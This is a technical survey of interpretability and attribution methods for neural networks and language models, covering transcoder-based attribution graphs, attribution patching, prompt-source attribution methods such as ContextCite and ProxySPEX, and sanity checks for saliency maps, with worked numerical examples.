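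Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which an internal feature reads the vector at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains that a person has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into layer 1. The cross-layer version also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original network contains that loop, the shorter graph misrepresents how the network works.

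A replacement model uses a transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

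The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so their predictions probably match more often on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

Even so, a model that often gives a different answer can't explain a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for every prompt they study:

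1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the output of every MLP layer, the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation.
2. Add an error term to each transcoder prediction, equal to the recorded MLP output minus the prediction.
3. Hold the attention weights and the divisors at their recorded values.

The result, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear steps are the thresholds of the internal features. Between features, the model only adds and multiplies by constants, so a single weight describes one feature's direct effect on another.

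The error terms correct the values but not the slopes. In the ripple example, subtracting the constant 0.01 sin(1000x0) would make g equal to f at the point x0, but the slope there could still be wrong by as much as 10. Ameisen and colleagues liken the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, but a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the slope at the point of expansion. Matching the original model's values on the prompt therefore doesn't show that the replacement would respond to a change in the same way.

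### An attribution graph by hand

An attribution graph shows how the active internal features contributed to a next-token logit on one prompt. Each edge is the activity of its source s times the linear weight from s to the target t:

A(s → t) = as · w(s → t)

The weight from a source node to a target node combines the source's write direction, the recorded attention weights between them, and the target's read direction. One backward pass from the target, with the nonlinear steps held constant, gives the weights from all earlier nodes.

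Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph could have one node each for an internal Dallas feature, an internal Texas feature, and the "Austin" logit. A fourth node, the error node, would supply the part of the Texas feature's input that the transcoders missed.

| Source | Target | Source's activity | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
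| Dallas | Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Error | Texas | | | 1 |
| Texas | "Austin" | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Dallas | "Austin" | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Texas feature receives 3 + 1 = 4. If its threshold is 1.5, it is active at 4. The logit is 8 + 2 = 10.

The edges describe the computation on this prompt exactly, but they give only an estimate of what would happen after a change. The Dallas feature adds 2 to the logit directly and 3 × 2 = 6 through Texas, so subtracting its contributions gives an estimate that removing it would lower the logit from 10 to 2. The logit would actually fall to 0, because Texas would then receive only 1, which is below its threshold, and switch off.

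Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. To get a node's influence, they multiply the edges along each of its paths to the logit and add up the results. In the example, Texas gets an influence of 0.8, Dallas gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and the error node gets 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

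### Error nodes and other gaps

An error node has no incoming edges, so influence can't be traced back past it. Two scores measure how much this matters. The graph's completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness property of attributions, is the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and gives the share of influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. In the Dallas example, the replacement score is 0.8 if the Dallas feature depends only on the word "Dallas".

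On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Pruning the graph lowers the scores further. For an acronym prompt, cutting it from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Error nodes sometimes hide the part of the computation that a researcher wants to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder is likely to imitate the network poorly on inputs unlike its training data, such as scrambled text.

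Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

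Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote an "I can't answer" response, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require finding out why the "I can't answer" features were inactive. Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

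Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for producing the graphs on open-weights models. Training the transcoders is the most compute-intensive step. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million internal features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on that model and GPT-2. They minimised reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score because optimising the score directly gave unstable results.

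### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph is a hypothesis about the original network, and testing it means changing an internal feature's contribution in that network. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse the activity of a group of similar features, keep the attention weights fixed, and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Reversing the features for the final 6 of 36 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the other mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Reversing the features for the final 9 of 59 changed the answer to 91. Both wrong answers keep the correct tens digit, as expected if the pathways are separate, but the graph doesn't explain why the last digits became 8 and 1.

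These tests are lenient. They change many features at once, measure mainly the direction of the effect, and use whichever range of layers produces the largest one. More systematic measurements gave mixed results. The influence of one internal feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a short link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

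Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, add a useful control by also intervening on randomly chosen features. They studied whether Qwen-3 models produce "an" rather than "a" because they are already planning the word "accountant". For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model's graph contained accountant features that promoted "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to produce "an", and multiplying them by five helped on examples where a model had failed. Removing random features also did harm sometimes, but boosting them never helped. The planning features had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", the more common choice.

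### Other targets and other kinds of model

A graph can explain any number that the network computes, and the choice of number makes a large difference. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces graphs back from a probe, a linear classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the network's internal vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the logit's graph changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clean elsewhere, and for truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features barely changed the probe's score.

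Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, apply the method to Gemma-3-4B, which answers questions about images. They train one transcoder for every MLP layer of the language part and use attention maps from the image encoder to interpret internal features that respond to image tokens. Features that combine a visual and a semantic concept appeared only in the higher layers. However, they ran their interventions on the model with its MLP layers replaced, so these tests show that the graph describes the substitute model, but not how closely it describes the original.

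Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in several steps, need a further adjustment because a layer's inputs change from step to step. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) gives each transcoder the current step as an input. Without this, the transcoders for the text part of the image generator FLUX.1 had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Each graph explains a single internal feature at one position and one step, not a whole image. Computing it takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100.

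Mazur and colleagues also tested interventions on sets of prompts and had annotators judge the images without knowing which had been altered. In one test, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. This is stronger evidence than a few selected pictures, although the cases tested came from an exploratory search of about 150 graphs.

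### Keeping the neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents a way to trace circuits without training a transcoder. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *ADAG*, it keeps the original network's forward pass and changes only the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation that treat each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. The target is the sum of the five highest logits, and a neuron's score is its activation times the resulting gradient of the target. The graph keeps neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of the target.

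Because the MLP layers stay in place, the method has no reconstruction error and needs no error nodes. But the modified slopes aren't the network's true derivatives, so the edges can be wrong even though the forward pass is exact, and they still need to be tested by intervention. The method also doesn't account for how the attention weights were computed.

Neuron circuits performed as well as equally sparse circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units. Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons above an activity threshold. These results are compatible because the first comparison used autoencoders and the second used transcoders. Using neurons avoids extra training, but a person then has to interpret units that often respond to several concepts.

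Arora and colleagues try to automate that work. They group neurons that depend on similar words in the prompt and have similar effects on the output, and a language model writes a label for each group. For the question about Dallas, this recovered groups for the city, for Texas and for naming a capital. They scored labels by how well another language model could use them to predict the groups' behaviour. On average, human and automatic labels were about equally good for predicting which words mattered (correlations of 0.779 for human labels and 0.774 for automatic ones), but automatic labels were better for predicting effects on the output (0.648 for human labels and 0.812 for automatic ones). The pipeline keeps the best-scoring of several candidate labels, which gives the automatic labels an advantage in this comparison.

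### Attribution patching

Activation patching is the most direct way to measure what an internal activation does. A researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. Each activation needs its own forward pass. The language part of Gemma-3-4B has 34 MLP layers with 10,240 neurons each, so patching every neuron for a 20-token prompt would take about seven million passes.

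Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an activation is a in the first run and a′ in the second, and L is the output of interest, then

change in L ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where the slope comes from the first run. For a smooth function, the error grows roughly with the square of the change, so halving a small change cuts the error to about a quarter. With a′ = 0, the estimate is minus the activation times its slope, which is gradient times input applied inside the network.

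The running example, f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), shows how the estimate fails for large changes. The ReLU receives h = 1 − x1 − x2, which is −1.5 at the input (2, 0.5) and 1 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Patch | True change in f | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's h into the run on (2, 0.5) | −1 | 0 |
| Input's h into the run on (0, 0) | 1 | 2.5 |

The first estimate misses the effect because of saturation. The second is too large because it continues the initial slope past the point where f stops rising. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced midpoints between the two values of h gives the right answer in both directions, as integrated gradients would, but takes five backward passes.

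Attention can cause the same failure. Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 10 and 0, so the first has an attention weight of about 0.99995. Swapping the scores would lower that weight to nearly 0. But softmax is almost flat at these scores, so the first-order estimate is a drop of only 0.0009.

A common way to use attribution patching is to rank all activations by their estimated effect and then actually patch the highest-ranked ones. This exposes overestimates like the 2.5 in the table, but it misses activations whose effect was wrongly estimated as zero, because they rank too low to be patched. Patching a random sample of the low-ranked activations as well gives some idea of how many important ones the ranking missed.

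## Attributing a language model's output to its prompt

Attribution graphs trace the steps inside a language model. Many users have the simpler question of which parts of the prompt led to the answer. Gradients and surrogate models can both address it, with some adjustments for text.

A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, so it can't change by a small amount, and the output has no slope with respect to it. But the model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that often has thousands of numbers, and every later step is differentiable. Gradient methods therefore compute the output's slope with respect to each number in the embedding and combine these slopes into one score per token.

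An answer also has many tokens. The model gives each one a probability that depends on the prompt and the answer so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σt log p(yt | prompt, y1, …, yt−1)

An analyst can explain the sum or each term separately. An example in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this choice can matter. The prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and asks for his hobbies. "Palm Coast" got a Shapley value of 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. On the log scale, 1.08 means the city almost triples the probability of golf. But the three values sum to −0.07, so an explanation of the total would suggest the city hardly mattered.

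Methods that alter the prompt usually keep the answer fixed. The analyst generates the answer once from the full prompt, then computes the probability the model assigns to that answer after each alteration. If the model wrote a new answer each time, the analyst would be comparing the probabilities of different texts.

### Gradients at the embeddings

The gradient procedure works as follows:

1. Generate an answer, or supply the text to explain.
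2. Run the prompt and the answer through the model together, and record the log-probability of each answer token.
3. Run the backward pass from one of these log-probabilities, or from their sum, to the prompt's embeddings.
4. For each prompt token, multiply every slope by the embedding's value in that dimension, or by its distance from a baseline embedding, and add up the products.
5. To score words or sentences, add up the scores of their tokens.

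Integrated gradients repeats the middle steps at points along a line from the baseline embeddings to the actual ones. Most of these points don't correspond to any real token.

Step 4 uses a dot product, which keeps the sign. The alternative is the gradient's norm, which ignores direction. It measures how sensitive the answer is to the token, but not whether the token supports the answer. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, the slopes are (4, 1), and the embedding differs from the baseline by (0.5, −1). The dot product is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 1, while the norm, taken as the sum of the absolute slopes, is 5. With integrated gradients, only the dot products add up to the change in log-probability.

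Captum has one class for methods that alter the prompt and another for gradient methods, which Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes.

| | LLMAttribution | LLMGradientAttribution |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Feature ablation, exact or sampled Shapley values, LIME, KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients, gradient times activation, GradientShap |
| Units | Tokens, or pieces of text that the user marks in a template | Tokens |
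| Quantity explained | Log-probability (default) or probability | Log-probability |
| Separate scores for each answer token | Yes, except with LIME and KernelSHAP | Yes |

According to Captum's source code, the gradient class runs the chosen method once per answer token and adds up the results. For an answer of 25 tokens, the default limit, integrated gradients with 50 steps would need 1,250 backward passes. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, a user who wants only the total could differentiate the summed log-probability instead, which takes 50 passes. The class also discards the scores of earlier answer tokens. Once an answer contains "New", the next token may be "York" almost regardless of the prompt, so low prompt scores for "York" do not indicate an error.

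### Choosing a baseline and units

For token inputs, Captum's default baseline is token 0, whichever token that is in the model's vocabulary. Padding tokens and the "unknown" token are other common choices. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) compared baselines for models that search for relevant documents. The best baseline replaced every ordinary token with the "unknown" token and left special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a text, in place.

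Single tokens are often poor units for methods that alter the prompt. Replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces the name of a city that doesn't exist. Miglani and colleagues recommend natural substitutes, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". They also suggest changing closely related features together, since replacing the city alone would give "Seattle, FL".

In another test, Miglani and colleagues used much larger units, treating each of four labelled film reviews in the prompt as one feature. All four reviews lowered the model's confidence that a new, favourable review was positive, even the one that called a film "an amazing story". Scoring each token separately would have spread this result over dozens of small scores.

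### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. When the model is about to produce a token, an attention layer adds up the value vectors vi of the earlier tokens. One backward pass gives wc, the slope of the next token's logit with respect to dimension c of that sum. Token i then gets the score

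Hi = ReLU(Σc wc λi vic)

where λi measures how strongly the layer attends to token i. Grad-ELLM adds up these scores over several layers and repeats the calculation for each answer token. As in Grad-CAM, the ReLU removes whatever counts against the answer. Unlike AttnLRP, the method passes no credit back through the attention weights.

Grad-ELLM computes λ by rescaling the raw similarity scores to run from 0 to 1. It doesn't use the model's actual attention weights because softmax often gives nearly all the weight to a few tokens. With scores of 10, 9 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003, while rescaling gives 1, 0.9 and 0. Rescaling brings out tokens that the layer nearly attended to, but it can also exaggerate small differences. With scores of 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02, the model attends to all three tokens about equally, but rescaling gives 0, 0.5 and 1.

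Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on sentiment, question answering and open-ended writing. They measured how much the model's predictions changed when they masked high-scoring words, masking the same expected number of words for every method. Grad-ELLM had the best average on Llama-3.1-8B (0.919, against 0.887 for DeepLIFT) and on Mistral-7B (0.520 against 0.517). The Llama result depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where scores were several times larger than elsewhere. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly below raw attention at 0.57. When they instead kept the high-scoring words, Grad-ELLM wasn't the best method on either model.

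The comparison also favours Grad-ELLM somewhat. Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each dataset and model using the same kind of score that they report, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. Grad-ELLM's clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.32 seconds to explain Llama's output for a film review, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients with 16 steps and 45.2 seconds for a method that blanks out each token in turn.

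### Removing sources and fitting a surrogate

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt LIME to long prompts. They divide the material supplied with a question into sources, usually sentences, and ask which of them led to a given statement:

1. Generate the answer with all the sources present.
2. Choose a random subset of the sources, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
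3. Compute the probability p of the original answer, or of one statement in it, given the shortened prompt.
4. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a weighted sum better than a probability.
5. Repeat, then use Lasso to fit a weighted sum with few nonzero coefficients.
6. Read the coefficients as the sources' scores.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. The surrogate was fitted with only 32 altered prompts, which is too few for ordinary least squares, but Lasso can succeed if most of the true coefficients are close to zero. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and their effects roughly added up, so the surrogate's predictions closely followed the model's real outputs. In news summaries and question answering, few sources mattered to a given statement, and Lasso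 needed fewer altered prompts than ordinary least squares for an accurate fit.

A high score means that a source made the statement more probable, whether or not the source supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and states something false, ContextCite can still give that sentence a high score, whereas a search for supporting evidence would find nothing. If the model answers from what it learned in training, all the scores should be near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that keeping only the most relevant sources and generating the answer again improved question answering on several benchmarks.

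### When two sources repeat the same fact

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model answers "1932". Sources A and B both give the year. Source C identifies the bridge the user means, which slightly raises the probability of that answer. The output to be attributed is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of answering "1932".

| Sources present | Probability of "1932" | Output | Weighted sum |
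|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | −3 | −2 |
| C | 0.12 | −2 | −1 |
| A or B | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| A or B, with C | 0.88 | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.73 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 0.88 | 2 | 3 |

Removing either A or B from the full prompt leaves the output at 2, because the other still supplies the year. Removing C lowers the output to 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives (0, 0, 1) and ranks C first, although removing A and B together would lower the output by 4. Saturation can make a plain gradient fail in the same way.

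The last column shows the best weighted sum when all eight subsets count equally and there is no penalty:

g = −2 + 2A + 2B + C

Half of the subsets without A also lack B. In those, adding A raises the output by 4, and in the others it changes nothing, so A's average effect is 2. The same applies to B. The surrogate splits the fact's credit of 4 equally between its two copies, and here the Shapley values are also (2, 2, 1). The surrogate's R-squared is only 0.69, because no weighted sum can represent that one copy is enough.

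With more copies, the fit gives each one much less than its Shapley value, as LIME did for shapes that span many patches. If five sources give the year, each copy has a Shapley value of 4/5 = 0.8 but a coefficient of only 4/16 = 0.25. All five copies then rank below C, and Lasso may drop them. This is a risk when a search returns several articles about the same event. Grouping near-duplicates into one source solves the problem, because even leave-one-out then gives the group the full 4.

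### Interactions

The surrogate can also include a term for the two copies together. The outputs in the table are exactly −3 + 4A + 4B − 4AB + C, where the −4AB term cancels the double counting. But 100 sources form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far too many to test separately.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, search for the important combinations with an intermediate surrogate. They mask random subsets of the features, record the model's outputs, and fit gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They then rewrite the fitted trees as

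f(S) = ΣT F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|

where S is the set of features present and each coefficient F(T) belongs to a set T of features that act together. In the bridge example, the coefficients for A, for B and for the pair are all −1. A weighted sum can use only the first two, so it misses a term that is just as large.

Trees suit this task because when a set of features is important, its subsets tend to be important too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when a set had one of the largest coefficients, over 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature did too. A tree can find the single features first and then split further to find the combinations. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' predictions.

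ProxySPEX fitted the models' outputs about 15–25% better than Lasso on average, and matched SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, with about a tenth of the model runs. Removing the features it selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by Lasso. But ProxySPEX needs many more runs than ContextCite's 32. Butler and colleagues used 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n masks for n features, which is roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX's accuracy kept improving after Lasso's had levelled off. It makes sense to start with the weighted sum and look for interactions only if the sum poorly predicts the model's output for unseen masks.

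### Models that return only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, which a closed service may not provide. One alternative is to generate a new answer from each altered prompt and measure how much it differs from the original answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of LIME that works this way. The prompts averaged about 15 sentences, and each explanation took 1,000 queries.

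Their own method, ESCI, replaces those queries with training. It first collects prompts and responses from the target model and trains an energy-based model on them. This surrogate gives each prompt-response pair a number, called energy, that is low when the two belong together and high when they are mismatched. A second network is then trained to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones have low energy with the target sentence and the rest have high energy. Because the surrogate is differentiable, its gradients can guide this training even though the target model's gradients are unavailable.

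Training took 20,000 queries, and each later explanation needs none. ESCI therefore uses fewer queries than this version of LIME once a user has more than 20 prompts to explain.

ESCI's explanations were less faithful than LIME's. Rezaee and colleagues asked models to write biographies from lists of facts, then measured how well the selected sentences alone could reproduce a target sentence, minus how well the remaining ones could. On Llama-3.1-8B, when a separate model judged whether the new text implied the target sentence, ESCI scored 0.108, LIME 0.131 and random selection −0.244. When they used the target sentence's log-probability instead, ESCI scored 0.124 and LIME 0.421. Matching similar strings in the prompt and the response scored 0.725 without querying the model, but it would probably do much worse on tasks that require more than restating facts.

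ESCI also learns which sentences usually appear together across many prompts, but it doesn't test what the target model would do if a particular sentence were missing. Rezaee and colleagues call their approach observational for this reason, and note that each surrogate they tested covers a single task.

### Access and prompt length

The table compares the cost of explaining one whole answer for a prompt of about 100 sentences.

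| Method | Access needed | Runs of the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Weights | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Weights | 50 forward and 50 backward |
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a fixed answer | 101 |
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed answer | 32 in the Antarctica example |
| ProxySPEX | Probability of a fixed answer | About 1,300 to 5,300 |
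| ESCI | Text only | None, after 20,000 for training |

When the weights are available, gradients can score every token of a long prompt with less compute than any other method. Memory can be the main constraint, since a backward pass has to keep or recompute the values from the forward pass. Huang and Chan limited integrated gradients to 16 steps partly for this reason. For sentences or documents, a surrogate is often the better choice even when gradients are available, because it measures the effect of actually removing a source.

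For very long prompts, an analyst can score large blocks of text first, then the sentences within the highest-scoring blocks. With 1,000 sentences, she could score 50 blocks of 20 sentences each, then score the 60 sentences in the top three blocks while keeping the rest of the prompt in place. Repeated facts are again a problem, because copies in different blocks split the attribution, and all of those blocks may score too low to be selected.

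For systems that retrieve documents before answering, Randl and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the retriever, whose documents may contain many tokens, and Shapley values to the language model, which receives only a few documents. They use at most ten altered prompts per document, which is enough to try every subset when there are five or fewer documents. For some combinations of models and dataset, the language model ignored the retriever's top-ranked document, or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one, in 70% or more of queries. The retriever's ranking therefore often fails to show which document most influenced the answer.

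## How to test an attribution

An attribution method returns numbers even when it has failed, and for an ordinary network nobody knows the correct numbers. A test can therefore only check for properties that a good attribution should have. The table lists the main checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | Extra work | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the attributions | Two forward passes | Numerical error or an unsupported layer |
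| Repeat with new random seeds | One explanation per seed | Too few samples |
| Change the baseline | One explanation per baseline | A conclusion that depends on the comparison |
| Test the surrogate on new samples | Often a few hundred queries | A surrogate that doesn't imitate the model |
| Randomise the weights | One explanation per randomised network | A map that doesn't depend on what the network learned |
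| Remove features | Tens to thousands of queries, or retraining | A ranking that doesn't predict the model's behaviour |
| Plant a known answer | Building test cases, sometimes training a model | A method that misses a feature the model uses |

### Four quick checks

The sum check applies only to methods that should satisfy completeness. It can reveal too few integration steps or a missing rule for some layer, but wrong attributions can still have the right sum.

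Rerunning LIME, KernelSHAP or expected gradients with new random seeds reveals sampling error, but two runs can agree and both be wrong. In the earlier SmoothGrad example with σ = 0.5 and 50 samples, two runs would both return exactly (0, 0) about 18% of the time, although the true average slope is 0.02. Repetition also can't reveal a badly chosen kernel width, because it misleads every run in the same way. Sarpong and Commey point out that training is also random, so a second network trained on the same data might have different attributions.

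Changing the baseline tests the analyst's conclusion more than it tests the method. Sarpong and Commey consider baseline dependence a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. Suppose a bank says that low income was the main reason for refusing a loan. An analyst could compare the applicant with all applicants and then only with accepted ones. If income is the main reason only in the second comparison, the bank should say that it is comparing the applicant with accepted ones.

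The analyst should measure a surrogate's R-squared on masks that weren't used to fit it. An unpenalised weighted sum of 20 patches plus a constant has 21 coefficients, so it can usually match any 21 outputs exactly, even random numbers. Its R-squared is then 1 on those masks but may be below zero on new ones, meaning it predicts worse than a constant would. If the fit is good on the old masks and poor on the new ones, more samples may help. If it is poor on both, a weighted sum is probably the wrong form for the surrogate. The masked inputs may still be unrealistic even if the surrogate fits new masks well.

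### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

1. **Weight randomisation.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input. Compare each new map with the original. In a variant, randomise only one layer at a time.
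2. **Label randomisation.** Shuffle the training labels and train a second network until it gets more than 95% of them right. It can do this only by memorising them. Compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested attribution methods by randomising a network's weights and, separately, by training a network on shuffled labels. It used a large network for ImageNet photographs and smaller ones for images of handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomised. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still covered most of each digit in a plausible way. Maps from the failing methods also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

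The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the maps after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute values of the maps also remained similar. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Four pixels are enough to reproduce this effect. Suppose two are blank, with value 0, and two contain ink, with value 1. The trained network's gradients for the inked pixels are 3 and −2, and the randomised network's are 2 and 2. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 2, 2). The rank correlation between these maps is 0 with signs and 0.94 with absolute values. The second correlation is high mostly because blank pixels get zero from any network. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients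 as passing both tests, which is fair only for signed maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the tasks used in the sanity checks confound the results. For example, if every photograph contains one prominent object, the maps for a trained network and a random one might both highlight it, but for different reasons. Their experiments on simple purpose-built tasks suggest that some of the original failures came from the tasks rather than the attribution methods.

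Binder and colleagues (2023) objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network is randomised. They showed that uninformative maps, in which neighbouring pixels are unrelated, easily get good scores on the usual similarity measures. They also found that randomising from the top down leaves traces of the original network. Strongly active channels in the lower layers are likely to influence the output even through random layers above them, so a sound method's maps should stay somewhat similar. Preprocessing also matters, since taking absolute values was enough to change the result for integrated gradients.

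A method that drew a new map of random numbers each time would pass the weight randomisation test perfectly. The test is therefore useful for rejecting methods whose maps never change, but it is a poor way to rank the others.

### Deletion and insertion

An analyst draws a deletion curve by removing features from highest attribution to lowest and plotting the model's output after each removal. She draws an insertion curve by starting with an empty or blurred input and plotting the output as she adds the features in the same order. A good ranking should give a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

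In the earlier question about when a bridge opened, sources A and B both give the year, and C identifies the bridge. The table shows the probability of the answer "1932" after each step, with the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1.

| Order | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.88, 0.88, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.05, 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.64 |
| A, C, B | 0.88, 0.88, 0.73, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.05, 0.73, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.69 |
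| C, A, B | 0.88, 0.73, 0.73, 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.49 |

A random order has an average area of 0.61 on both curves. Leave-one-out ranks C first, which is worse than random on both. The Shapley values put A and B first, which gives the best deletion score. But the order A, C, B is best for insertion and worst for deletion, because one copy of the year is enough to produce the answer, while removing the year requires deleting both copies. Reporting only one curve can therefore give a one-sided result.

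The curves use only the ranking. Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, also tests the sizes of the attributions:

infidelity = E[(I · w − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is the amount subtracted from each feature, w is the attribution per unit of change, and E is the average over a chosen set of alterations. In the running example, suppose the alterations set x1, x2 or both to zero. The output drops by 0.5, 0 and 1 respectively. The average slopes from integrated gradients, (0.4, 0.4), predict drops of 0.8, 0.2 and 1, so the infidelity is 0.04. The plain gradient predicts no drop, so its infidelity is 0.42. For very small alterations, however, the plain gradient is exactly right and the slopes from integrated gradients are wrong.

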